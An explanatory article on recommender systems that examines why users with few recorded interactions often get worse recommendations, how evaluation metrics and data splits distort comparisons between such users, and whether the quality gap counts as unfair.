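# Unequal recommendation quality for data-rich and data-poor users, and whether it is unfair

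## How recommenders learn from users, and why some users supply far more data

A recommender system is software that uses past behaviour to pick and rank items for each user, such as films, products, posts or jobs. It learns from interactions, which are recorded acts by a user towards an item, such as a click, purchase, rating or play. On most services, a minority of heavy users produces most of the interactions, and everyone else produces a few each. Many studies find that users with few interactions get worse recommendations than users with many, though some find the reverse. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret such a difference, and in particular about whether it is unfair.

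### From interactions to a ranked list

A typical recommender scores each item by its estimated usefulness to a particular user, then shows the highest-scoring items in order. Methods differ in the data they use to compute the scores. Content-based filtering uses descriptions of the items. For example, trained analysts scored songs on hundreds of musical characteristics for the internet radio service Pandora. Collaborative filtering uses only records of which users interacted with which items (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, 2022).

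That record is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Here is an invented one for a very small film service, where a 1 marks a film the user has played.

| | Alien | Blade Runner | Arrival | Casablanca | Notting Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Carla | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Eve | | | | 1 | |

The empty cells are ambiguous. Ben may have rejected Arrival or may never have heard of it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that systems which passively track purchases, viewing and browsing gather little evidence of what people dislike.

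To recommend a film to Ben, the system first measures how similar he is to each other user. A common measure, cosine similarity, divides the number of films two people have both played by the square root of the product of their totals. Ben has played two films and Ana has played three, including both of his, so their similarity is 2/√6, or about 0.82. Ben's similarity to Dev is 0.71, and his similarity to Carla and Eve is 0 because he shares no films with them. For each film Ben has not played, the system then adds up his similarity to every user who has played it. Arrival scores about 1.5 because both Ana and Dev played it. Casablanca scores 0.71 from Dev alone, and Notting Hill scores 0, so Arrival is first on Ben's list.

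Eve has played one film, Casablanca. Her nearest neighbour is Carla, so her list starts with Notting Hill, followed by the three science-fiction films, which tie. If she had played Alien instead, Blade Runner would come first and Notting Hill would score zero. The method produces no list for a sixth user with an empty row.

Many services compare columns (films) instead of rows (users). Two films count as similar when the same people watch both, and a film's score for Eve is the sum of its similarities to the films in her history. Heavy users affect these similarities. In *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?*, Favier, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) imagine a service with 100 equally good films. Half the users are casual viewers, who watch any given film with probability 0.01, and half are binge watchers, who watch it with probability 0.20 and so supply about 95% of the views. Everyone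 picks at random, yet any two films appear in the same history 1.82 times as often as chance would predict, because a person who has seen one film is probably a binge watcher and therefore more likely to have seen any other. In MovieLens 1M, a public set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, differences in user activity alone explained 81% of the systematic difference between the observed film pairings and those expected by chance. Favier and colleagues leave open whether this distorts the final recommendations, and by how much.

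Another method, matrix factorization, gives every user and every item a vector, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. An item's score for a user is the dot product of their vectors, found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose each vector has only two entries, one roughly for science fiction and one roughly for romance. Ben might have the vector (1.2, 0.1), Arrival (0.9, 0.3) and Notting Hill (0.1, 1.1). Arrival then scores 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.11 for Ben, and Notting Hill scores 0.23. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) describe the method as the basis of most of the models in their winning entries to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

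Nobody fills in these numbers by hand. The system predicts a rating that it already has on record, compares the prediction with the real value, and shifts both vectors a little in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this over all the known ratings, many times. Formally, it looks for the item vectors q and user vectors p that minimise the following quantity, summed over every known rating r:

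(r − q·p)² + λ(‖q‖² + ‖p‖²)

The second part penalises large entries, which keeps the vectors from fitting noise in the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum contains one term per rating, so people who rate the most items have the most influence on the item vectors, which affect everyone's scores. Separately, five ratings are too few to determine the fifty numbers in a light user's own vector.

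Koren and colleagues also add a baseline to the score. In their example, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and a critical user called Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. For users with no ratings, the score is only the baseline, which ranks the films in the same order for all of them.

Many current recommenders treat a user's history as a sequence. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a Netflix model that takes in a user's events in order and learns to predict later ones, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Each training cycle uses 2 trillion tokens, or units, of recorded behaviour. Recommenders built on language models generate the next item's identifier piece by piece. This identifier may be a number,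 a title or a code derived from the item's description. Models of this kind can work from whatever history a person has, even if the training data didn't include that person.

### How uneven the records are

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, counted users' interactions in three Amazon datasets. Only 15.4% of users in the beauty dataset, 21.2% in the grocery dataset and 15.0% in the health dataset had ten or more interactions in the training data, and fewer than 3% had thirty or more. Xuan, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *On User-side Fairness in Negative Sampling for Recommender Systems*, split the users of four datasets into quarters by activity and calculated each quarter's share of all interactions.

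| Dataset | Least active quarter | Second | Third | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 5% | 10% | 21% | 64% |
| Amazon Beauty | 12% | 16% | 21% | 51% |
| Book Crossing (books) | 3% | 5% | 11% | 80% |
| Pinterest (images) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 35% |

In MovieLens 1M, the least active quarter of users average roughly 33 ratings each, while the most active quarter average more than 400. The skew varies by dataset, and activity is much more even in Pinterest data. Activity also differs widely among less active users. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) reports that the median MovieLens user has 3.56 times as many interactions as the user at the tenth percentile, and that the ratio is 6.63 in Open e-commerce, a shopping dataset.

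Public datasets probably understate how many people have very thin records, because researchers tend to remove the least active users. Most work on recommenders does this because it makes testing easier, according to *Addressing the Cold User Problem for Model-Based Recommender Systems* (2017). The Amazon datasets that Li and colleagues used, for example, include only people with at least five reviews. *From Head to Tail*, by Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), instead used two months of click logs from Tmall, Alibaba's shopping app, covering 36 million users in the summer of 2025. Of those users, 85.58% had fewer than five interactions in the training period. In MovieLens 1M, by contrast, even the least active fifth of users have histories of 17 to 36 films, according to *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026).

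Data-rich users, or head users, are the minority with the most recorded interactions, and data-poor users, or tail users, are the majority with few. Papers also call the two groups active and inactive, heavy and light, loyal and non-loyal, or advantaged and disadvantaged. The last pair, which Li and colleagues use, suggests that the difference is unfair before that has been established. Papers also draw the line between the groups in different places. Li and colleagues call the top 5% of users advantaged and everyone else disadvantaged, while Yan and colleagues count anyone with fewer than five interactions as a tail user, so a person with 30 interactions could be data-rich in one study and data-poor in another.

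### Four kinds of data-poor user

A user can have a short record for several reasons, the simplest being that they are new. In *Getting to Know You* (January 2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues studied how the film site MovieLens could learn about new users by asking them to rate films when they signed up. One pilot asked about the films that divided opinion most, since those answers carry the most information, but two people had to look through several hundred films each before they found ten they had seen. In offline tests, the researchers simulated newcomers by hiding existing users' ratings and revealing them gradually. They included only people with at least 200 ratings, so the simulated newcomers were all heavy users.

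A new user who stays will build up a record, but an occasional user may not. Someone who rents a film every other month can have an account for years and still be data-poor. In this case, the sparse record accurately reflects how little the person uses the service.

Other people use a service heavily but withhold data from it. They may skip the ratings, delete their history or refuse tracking. Skipping the ratings has a limited effect because, as Koren and colleagues note, a system can gather behavioural information whether or not the user is willing to rate anything. To withhold that information too, users have to block its collection.

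The last kind of user is active where the system cannot record the activity or cannot tell whose it is. People watch films at a friend's house and buy books in shops. Koren and colleagues mention that the person rating items in a household can change over time, so that one account mixes several people's tastes. Such an account may look data-rich although the system knows little about any one of its users. A user's records can also be held in a different part of the same company. *Quantizing Intent* (2026) describes an ad-ranking system in which 8% of users had almost no history with ads. Many such users are still active in the platform's main feed, and when the developers added a summary of feed activity to the model, its results improved by 1.5% for that 8% and by only 0.1% for the 28% with the longest ad histories.

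A user with five recorded purchases may be a newcomer, a rare shopper, a person who guards their privacy or somebody who does most of their shopping elsewhere, and we cannot tell which from the count alone. The difference may matter a good deal for fairness, since only some of these users chose to leave a short record.

### Cold start

The extreme case is cold start, the problem of recommending to a user, or recommending an item, with almost no recorded interactions. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) defined it for items that nobody had yet rated. They proposed recommending a new film through its cast, by finding people in the data who like those actors. In a footnote, they extended the term to new users and traced it to a 1997 paper. Rashid and colleagues (2002) called the user side of cold start the new user problem. Researchers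 have worked on cold start for more than two decades, and it remains a problem.

Recommending new items is harder than recommending to new users. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recommenders, eight of them generative, on both tasks. To imitate new users, the study kept a tenth of users out of training, then gave the system between one and ten past interactions for each. On Amazon toy purchases, the recommender OneRec placed 8.0% of the hidden test items in its top ten for users it had trained on, and 6.0% for new users. For new items, the figure was 0.4%. Larger versions of another model, TIGER, did better in all settings, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases stayed large.

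Only some data-poor users are cold-start cases. Someone who has bought eight things in five years is not new, and the system has some data about them.

### Users and items

Data is unevenly distributed across items as well as users. In the Tmall data, 95.8% of about 300 million items appeared on users' screens fewer than ten times during the training period. Many researchers have studied popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to show popular items too often, and its effects on the artists, authors and sellers behind less popular items. Ekstrand and colleagues credit Robin Burke with the distinction between provider-side fairness, which concerns the people who supply items, and consumer-side fairness, which concerns the people who receive recommendations. Other writers call these the item side and the user side. Unequal quality for data-rich and data-poor users is a question of user-side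 fairness.

The evidence suggests that data-poor users tend to prefer popular items, and that unusual tastes are more common among data-rich users. In MovieLens 1M, the test films of the least active fifth of users had 933 interactions on average, compared with 545 for the most active fifth. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) divided users in three other datasets, covering places visited, business reviews and books, by activity and by taste for unpopular items. Those who were both active and fond of obscure items made up roughly a quarter of users and supplied 38% to 45% of all interactions. Recommending more obscure items could therefore help their sellers and please many data-rich users, but do little for someone with a short history who wants a well-known film.

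### A limit, a business problem or a wrong

If data-poor users get worse recommendations on some service, one might regard this as a technical limit for which nobody is to blame. Koren and colleagues observe that it is difficult to reach general conclusions about people's taste when they supply very few ratings. A shop would see a business problem. *Addressing the Cold User Problem* warns that a webshop can lose a sale and then the customer. Li and colleagues go further and call the disparity unfair because they attribute it to bias in the data and in some of the algorithms.

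Worse service for data-poor users may be a technical limit, a business problem, a wrong, or all three, and what developers should do about it depends on which of these apply. A business has reason to improve these users' recommendations as far as the improvement pays for itself. If the worse service wrongs them, developers ought to correct it even when that is unprofitable, and perhaps even if service for data-rich users gets somewhat worse.

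## How recommendation quality is compared between users

Most researchers test recommenders offline, without showing recommendations to anyone. They hide some of the recorded interactions (the test items), train the system on the rest, and check whether its recommendation lists contain the test items. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published studies relied on offline tests. A weakness of these tests is that they count a recommended film as a mistake if the user would have loved it but never came across it.

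### Scoring one list

Suppose researchers hide four films that a user, Farah, has watched from a recommender system. The system then recommends ten films to her, including two of the hidden four, ranked first and fourth.

| Place on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test item? | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Value of a hit in this place | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

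A test item that appears on the list is a hit. If h is the number of hits and m the number of test items, four common metrics for a list of ten are:

- Precision at 10, the share of the list that consists of hits: h/10. Farah's is 2/10, or 20%.
- Recall at 10, the share of the test items that reached the list: h/m. Hers is 2/4, or 50%.
- F1 at 10, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2h/(10 + m). Hers is 4/14, or 28.6%.
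- Hit rate at 10, which is 1 if there is at least one hit and 0 otherwise. Hers is 1, and the average over many users is the share of them who got a hit.

Unlike the other four metrics, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) depends on the order of the ten films. A hit in place i is worth 1/log₂(i + 1), shown in the last row of the table, and a list is worth the sum of its hits. Farah's list is worth 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best possible list would have her four test items in the first four places and be worth 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56. Her NDCG is therefore 1.43/2.56 = 0.56. If her hits moved down to ninth and tenth place, it would drop to 0.23, while the other four scores would stay the same.

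### How the number of test items limits a score

Heavy users usually have more test items than light users, and this affects the scores even when the recommendations are equally good. If a tenth of everyone's interactions go into the test set, someone with ten interactions has one test item, someone with 40 has four, and someone with 400 has 40. Even if each of them gets a perfect list, with as many of their test items as will fit, all at the top, their scores can differ because they have different numbers of test items.

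| Interactions | Test items | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 | F1 at 10 | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 100% | 18.2% | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 57.1% | 1 |
| 400 | 40 | 100% | 25% | 40% | 1 |

No recommender could do better for any of these three people. Yet the lightest user's precision is a tenth of the heaviest user's, while their recall is four times as high. A researcher who reports only precision will therefore tend to find that data-poor users are worse off, and one who reports only recall may find the reverse from the same lists. The highest possible F1 is also low for people with one or two test items. It rises to 100% at ten test items and then declines.

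Li and colleagues used F1 at 10 as their main metric and put a tenth of the data in the test set. Users in their Amazon datasets have about nine or ten reviews on average, so many of the data-poor users probably have only one test item. The highest possible F1 for a user with one test item is 18.2%, because at most one of the ten recommendations can be correct.

NDCG largely avoids the problem because it divides each user's score by the best score possible for that user. When a list is imperfect, though, a user with many test items still has more chances of a lucky hit near the top.

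### Which interactions to hide

The number of test items a user has depends on how researchers split the data. In a random split, they set aside a fixed share of interactions, often 10% or 20%, either from the whole dataset or from each user's history. If they draw 10% from the whole dataset, a user with five interactions has a 59% chance of having no test items and dropping out of the comparison. Before the split, researchers usually filter out users or items with too few interactions. In a review of 517 papers, Mancino and colleagues classed 73.7% of data-preparation steps as based on interaction counts, and most of those steps were filters of this kind.

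Leave-one-out testing hides one interaction per user, usually the latest. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found some version of it in 77.3% of 75 recent papers on recommenders that treat histories as sequences. Every user has exactly one test item, so the maximum score is the same for everyone, and hit rate equals recall. This makes leave-one-out attractive for comparing data-rich and data-poor users. But it yields only one hit or miss per person, whether that person has 400 interactions or five, so the results mean little until researchers average them over many users. It also lets the system learn from interactions that happened after the one it is predicting. If a user left the service in 2019, the system might predict their last film using what other people watched in 2023.

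Gusak and colleagues prefer to train on everything before a chosen date and test on what comes after, since a working service has to predict in this way. But people who do nothing after that date have no test items, and occasional users are more likely to be among them. When Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) split a set of ten million film ratings by date in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, only 1,523 of the 49,378 remaining users had any test items.

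Researchers who keep several test items per user must also choose how to average the results. If they average over all test items, a user with 40 items counts 40 times as much as a user with one, and the overall figure mostly reflects heavy users. Gusak and colleagues average within each user first, so each user has equal weight.

### All items, or a sample of 100

To produce a list of ten, a system should score every item in the catalogue. This takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have the system rank the test items against a random sample of other items, typically about 100.

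Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, show how misleading sampling can be. In their example, recommender A always ranks the test item 100th in a catalogue of 10,000, so its recall at 10 is zero. Only about 1% of the other items rank above the test item, so in a random sample of 99 of them, about one does. The test item then ranks about second, and recall rises to 100%. Recommender C ranks one test item second and four others between 212th and 5,342nd, which gives it a true recall of 20% and a sampled recall of 57%. Sampling therefore makes A look better than C, although C is better on the full catalogue. In their experiment with real recommenders on MovieLens data, sampling made the worst recommender look like the best.

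The same arithmetic applies whether the comparison is between recommenders or between groups of users. Suppose data-poor users' test items always ranked around 100th, while some of data-rich users' test items ranked at the top and others very low. Data-rich users would then score better than data-poor users when test items are ranked against the full catalogue, but worse when they are ranked against a sample of it.

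Sampling also raises the scores users get by chance, and raises them more for users with more test items. Li and colleagues ranked each user's test items among 100 items the user had never interacted with. If these candidates were ordered at random, a user with one test item would have an expected F1 of 1.8% and an expected NDCG of 0.045, while a user with ten would have 9.1% and 0.09. On a full catalogue of 10,000 items, chance would add almost nothing to either user's scores. Xuan and colleagues avoided sampling by ranking all items outside each user's training history.

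### From individual scores to a gap between groups

Once every user has a score, the simplest way to measure the quality gap is to average the scores within each group and subtract. Li and colleagues call the result user-oriented group fairness, or UGF. For groups Z₁ and Z₂ and a metric M, such as F1 or NDCG:

UGF = | average of M over users in Z₁ − average of M over users in Z₂ |

A UGF of zero means that the groups have the same average, whether both get good lists or both get useless ones. Because UGF is an absolute value, it does not show which group is worse off. Li and colleagues also set a maximum UGF as a constraint when they re-rank finished lists.

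To compare more than two groups, Xuan and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the groups' recall scores by their mean. If four groups have a recall of 10%, 12%, 14% and 20%, the mean is 14%, the standard deviation is 3.7 points and the ratio is 0.27. Doubling every group's recall would double the UGF between any two groups but leave this ratio unchanged.

Another option is to report only the score of the worst-off group, ignoring differences between groups. This suits anyone who cares more about poor service than about inequality, because the score rises only when the worst-off group does better. Xuan and colleagues report such a minimum, but they decide in advance that the worst-off group is the least active quarter of users. That quarter may not have the lowest recall, because the maximum possible recall is lower for users with many test items.

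All these numbers depend on where researchers draw the line between groups. Li and colleagues use the top 5%, many studies use halves, and Xuan and colleagues use quarters because they think large groups contain too much variation. Tenths are finer still. Suppose that on service A, the most active tenth of users have an average NDCG of 0.40 and everyone else has 0.20, while on service B, the least active tenth have 0.20 and everyone else has 0.40. If users are split into halves by activity, the gap between the two averages is 0.04 on both services, although most users have 0.20 on A and 0.40 on B.

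| Groups compared | Gap on service A | Gap on service B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% and everyone else | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| More active and less active half | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Most active and least active quarter | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Most active and least active tenth | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Comparing halves makes both gaps look small. Li and colleagues' cut-off would reveal the gap on service A but barely show the one on service B, where a small group of very light users gets half the quality everyone else gets. Comparing the top and bottom tenths reveals both gaps, but does not distinguish a service that favours a few people from one that neglects a few. Researchers need to report the average for each tenth to show that difference.

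Li and colleagues also grouped people by two other measures of activity, total spending and the price of their most expensive purchase. For one recommender on the grocery data, the UGF in NDCG was 32 points when they grouped by number of interactions and 13 when they grouped by highest price.

### Differences between individuals

Some researchers measure how much scores vary across all users instead of comparing groups. The usual measures are the standard deviation and the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini index is 0 when all users have the same score and approaches 1 when only one user has a score above 0.

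The standard deviation and the Gini index can move in opposite directions after the same change. In leave-one-out testing, each user's hit rate is either 0 or 1. If a share p of users get a hit, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and the Gini index is 1 − p. Raising the overall hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore raises the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.40, which looks less fair, but lowers the Gini index from 0.90 to 0.80, which looks fairer. Rampisela and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested seven real recommenders on four datasets of films, music and videos. The more accurate recommenders tended to be less fair by standard deviation and fairer by the Gini index.

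The comparison also depends on which score goes into the formula. In *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018) applied the Gini index to users' satisfaction, defined as the predicted value of the items recommended to a user divided by the predicted value of the system's top choices for that user. They wanted to know who loses when a service changes its lists to include a wider range of items. With one recommender, a change that raised the share of films recommended to at least one person from 1.6% to 60.5% increased a related measure of disparity from 0.2% to 20.1%. But if the service shows everyone its top choices, everyone has perfect satisfaction by this definition, however inaccurate the predictions for data-poor users are. These measures are therefore of little use for finding a quality gap caused by a lack of data.

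Another approach measures envy. A user envies another if the other's list would have given them a higher score than their own list did. Researchers report the average envy, the average of each user's greatest envy, or the share of users whose envy exceeds some threshold. Users with equal scores can still envy each other. Unequal scores also don't imply envy. For example, if Carla's only test item is an obscure documentary that appears on nobody's list, her score is zero, but she envies nobody. Envy-based measures therefore miss people whom the system serves badly because their tastes are rare. Measured envy can also be very small. In the 2026 tests, exchanging lists seldom improved anyone's precision by much, and one of the three measures never exceeded 0.0052.

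Fairness between groups is a poor guide to fairness between individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to recommend films, jobs and music, and compared nine measures of group fairness with three of individual fairness. They grouped people by demographic traits such as age, gender and occupation. On the film data, the model with the most accurate recommendations had a Gini index of 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals. For music, the figures were 0.16 and 0.46. Variation within groups was nearly as large as variation across all individuals, and no individual measure reliably ranked the models in the same order as any group measure.

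Groups based on activity could also have similar averages even though many people in each get nothing useful. However, part of the variation between individuals is luck. Someone with one test item may score 0 on a list full of films they would enjoy, and it would take many more test items to tell whether the low score came from luck or poor recommendations. Luck also affects the results for small groups. *Stairway to Fairness* finds that group fairness declines as researchers divide people more finely, but the typical group in the job data had seven members, so some of the decline may be noise.

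### Counting only differences between similar users

The measures so far treat every difference in quality alike. A common definition of individual fairness is narrower and requires only that similar people get similar treatment. To capture this, Rampisela and colleagues proposed Pairwise User unFairness (PUF) in their 2026 paper. PUF takes every pair of users, multiplies the difference in their scores by their similarity, and averages the results:

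PUF = average over all pairs (u, v) of similarity(u, v) × | score of u − score of v |

Suppose two users have NDCG scores of 0.6 and 0.2, a difference of 0.4. This difference is multiplied by the users' similarity, so the pair contributes 0.36 to the average if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.04 if it is 0.1.

To test PUF, Rampisela and colleagues began with ideal lists for everyone and then replaced them with useless lists for 10% of users at a time. Inequality should be greatest when about half the users have useless lists. Both PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern, but the Gini index kept rising as more users received useless lists. However, PUF stayed below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the researchers assigned the largest score differences to the most similar pairs of users, because most pairs have little in common. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) warn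 in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* that people misread a measure if they do not know how much of its scale it can reach.

The main difficulty in comparing data-rich and data-poor users is how to define similarity. Rampisela and colleagues calculate it from past interactions, either as cosine similarity or as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two people share divided by the number that at least one of them has interacted with. Both measures are limited when one person has far fewer interactions than the other. If two people have a and b interactions, with a smaller than b, their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed a/b and their cosine similarity cannot exceed √(a/b). For example, two MovieLens 1M users with 33 and 400 ratings, roughly the averages for the least and most active quarters, have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.08 and a cosine similarity of 0.29 even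 if the heavy user has rated all of the light user's films. Rampisela and colleagues rescale the similarities within each dataset, but pairs with very unequal records still count for less than pairs with equal ones. PUF can therefore be close to zero even when data-poor users get far worse recommendations than data-rich users.

Rampisela and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that "two dissimilar users cannot expect to get similar treatment", and they list the amount of past interaction among the relevant differences. This makes sense if developers are responsible only for how they use the data they have. Two users are then similar when the system has the same evidence about both, and the system is unfair only if it uses that evidence to give one of them better recommendations than the other.

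Someone who objects to the quality gap itself would define similarity by taste. A person with 33 ratings and a person with 400 may like the same films and want good recommendations equally. If the short record is the reason for the worse recommendations, it seems odd to also use it to show that the two people are too different to compare. However, similarity of taste is hard to measure when one record is short. One partial solution is to compare heavy users with themselves, by hiding all but 33 of a user's 400 ratings and measuring how much worse the recommendations become. This keeps taste constant, but it is the taste of a heavy user, and light users may want something else.

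One could also count people as similar if they had the same opportunity to supply data. A newcomer could then complain of unfairly receiving worse recommendations, but a long-standing user who had turned off tracking could not. To apply this definition, researchers would need to know why each user has little data, which interaction counts do not show.

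## The view that unequal quality is itself unfair

Some researchers think it is unfair for a service to give data-poor users worse recommendations than data-rich users. Fu, Xian and colleagues (2020) made an early case for this in *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs*, and Li and colleagues (2021) extended it to recommenders in general. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, define user-oriented fairness as equal average quality for the two groups, or a UGF of zero. Han and colleagues add that real recommenders usually cannot meet this standard. Fu and colleagues say they do not seek absolute parity, because users' preferences differ. In practice, these researchers try to narrow the gap, and consider a system fairer when the gap is smaller.

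The view is a form of egalitarianism, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fairness in Recommendation* as requiring a substantively equal distribution of advantages. They think most definitions of fairness in machine learning are egalitarian. The view is also comparative, meaning that what people are due depends partly on what others get. Suppose a light user is recommended ten films and two are good. On this view, that is unfair to the user if heavy users get five good films out of ten, but not if everyone gets two.

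Put as an argument, the view is roughly this:

1. People who use the same service have an equal claim to good recommendations, unless some difference between them justifies unequal treatment.
2. Having fewer recorded interactions does not justify it.
3. So it is unfair if people get worse recommendations because they have fewer recorded interactions.

The "unless" makes the starting point hard to reject, and defenders of the view can allow exceptions. In *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026) accept that paying users should get better recommendations, as long as the service does not neglect everyone else. The disagreement is mostly about whether a user's short record also justifies a difference in quality.

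### Bias in the data and the algorithm

Li and colleagues (2021) attribute the gap in recommendation quality to bias in the data and in some algorithms, and compare it with popularity bias. A popular film gets more exposure partly because the system has more data about it, even if a less popular film would suit the user better. Similarly, a heavy user gets better recommendations because the system has more data about that user, not because they deserve or need better ones.

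A difference in recommendation quality is not unfair just because it has a statistical cause. Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic deviation from an intended target, without any moral judgement, and "unfairness" to mean a breach of a moral, legal or ethical standard. Such a bias may cause unfairness or be unrelated to it, and developers may even introduce one on purpose to correct another. Showing that a bias is unfair therefore also requires showing that data-poor users should not have to bear the disadvantage it causes.

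It is also unclear whether the data are biased. A 2022 survey by Li and colleagues, which shares four authors with the 2021 paper, describes two kinds of bias in data. Statistical bias arises when data misrepresent the population, for instance because some records are systematically missing. Pre-existing bias arises when accurate data reflect biased decisions, as when a company trains a hiring system on the choices of a recruiter who favoured one race. Someone who watches films at a friend's house has a record with missing entries, which fits the description of statistical bias. Neither description fits someone who rents a film every other month, because that person's record is short but accurate. Their taste is just harder to predict. The survey cites medical researchers who make a similar point about predicting survival for elderly cancer patients. They say some tasks may be inherently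 harder for some groups, so not every gap in accuracy needs to be removed.

The charge of bias in the algorithm is stronger, because developers choose the algorithm. Many recommenders learn by comparing each item a user chose with items the user did not choose, and developers decide how many unchosen items to use. Xuan and colleagues found that using more unchosen items generally improved recommendations for active users but could worsen them for inactive users. A developer who looks only at the overall average might therefore adopt a setting that makes some people's recommendations worse, and could not blame the result on a lack of data. The argument from bias works best for the part of the gap that another feasible design would remove. To call the rest unfair, an egalitarian would have to argue that a disadvantage can be unfair even when nobody could have prevented it.

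### A model shaped by a minority

A second complaint is that a few people's behaviour shapes a model that serves everyone. The recommenders that Fu and colleagues studied connect users to products through paths of relations. For example, a system might suggest a bracelet to a customer because someone who bought the same key chain also bought the bracelet. The systems sample these paths in proportion to how common they are in the whole dataset, and Fu and colleagues argue that the most active users' purchases therefore overwhelm everyone else's.

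Han and colleagues measured influence more directly. They trained a recommender on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, and recorded how strongly each user's data pushed the model to change during one pass through the data. Data-rich users generally had more effect, much like voters in an election where some people have hundreds of votes and most have a handful.

But users with little influence on the model can still get good recommendations. In the invented film service described earlier, the system recommended Arrival to Ben only because Ana and Dev, who had longer records, had watched it. Without their records, it would have had nothing to recommend to him. Heavy users' influence harms light users when the two groups' tastes differ and fitting the heavy users' tastes makes the model fit the light users' tastes less well. Researchers can test for this by giving heavy users' data less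 weight and checking whether light users' recommendations improve. Han and colleagues measured which users influenced the model, but not who would have benefited from a different model. Ekstrand and colleagues think that one user's good results do not usually cause another's bad results.

The comparison with voting is also imperfect. Many people value an equal vote for its own sake. It is less clear why anyone would want equal influence over a film recommender, except to get better recommendations.

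### The badly served majority

Li and colleagues (2021) also point out that data-poor users are the majority, so serving them badly lowers the system's overall quality. Fu and colleagues write that the service sacrifices the performance that "the vast majority of users" get.

When researchers define data-rich users as the top 5%, the other 95% are data-poor on any service. Han and colleagues instead counted users at several fixed thresholds for the number of interactions. Only 2% of Gowalla users and 3% of users in a dataset from the review site Epinions had at least 100 interactions, but 46% of MovieLens users did.

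A more serious problem is that the argument supports raising average quality rather than making quality equal. If 95% of users are data-poor, raising their quality by one point raises the average by 0.95 points, while the same improvement for data-rich users raises it by only 0.05. This is a good reason to improve recommendations for data-poor users, even for someone who does not care about the gap. But if the badly served group were small, the same argument would count against helping it, which egalitarians would hardly accept.

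The results of Fu and colleagues show that a recommender can meet one of the two aims without meeting the other. They re-ranked the output of a recommender called HeteroEmbed to narrow the gap between the most active 5% of Amazon customers and everyone else. The table gives NDCG at 10 as a percentage.

| Data | Version | Data-poor users | Data-rich users | Gap | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
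| CDs and vinyl | Original | 6.5 | 15.8 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| CDs and vinyl | Re-ranked | 7.7 | 16.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Clothing | Original | 3.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Clothing | Re-ranked | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

On the CD data, recommendations improved for both groups and the average rose by 1.1 points, but most of the gap remained. On the clothing data, the gap almost disappeared, mainly because data-rich users' recommendations got worse, and the average rose by only 0.3 points. Someone who cares about the majority's recommendations should prefer the CD result, while someone who cares about equality should prefer the clothing result.

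### Who counts as advantaged

The word "advantaged" suggests unfairness before anyone has shown it, and it is also ambiguous. Han and colleagues define advantaged users as those with more satisfying recommendations, but then sort people by number of interactions, on the grounds that active users are more likely to be advantaged. The claim that advantaged users get better recommendations is true by definition if "advantaged" means "better served", but researchers have to test it on each service if the word means "more active".

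Li and colleagues (2021) ran such tests and found that the group they labelled advantaged got more accurate recommendations. This justifies the label for their data, but it does not show that the advantage is unfair. Baidya and colleagues say they use "unfairness" and "disparity" as synonyms, so in their terms no disparity can be fair. They also look for badly served users among people with either low measured recommendation quality or few interactions, so someone with a short record can be a candidate for help even if the system predicts their choices well.

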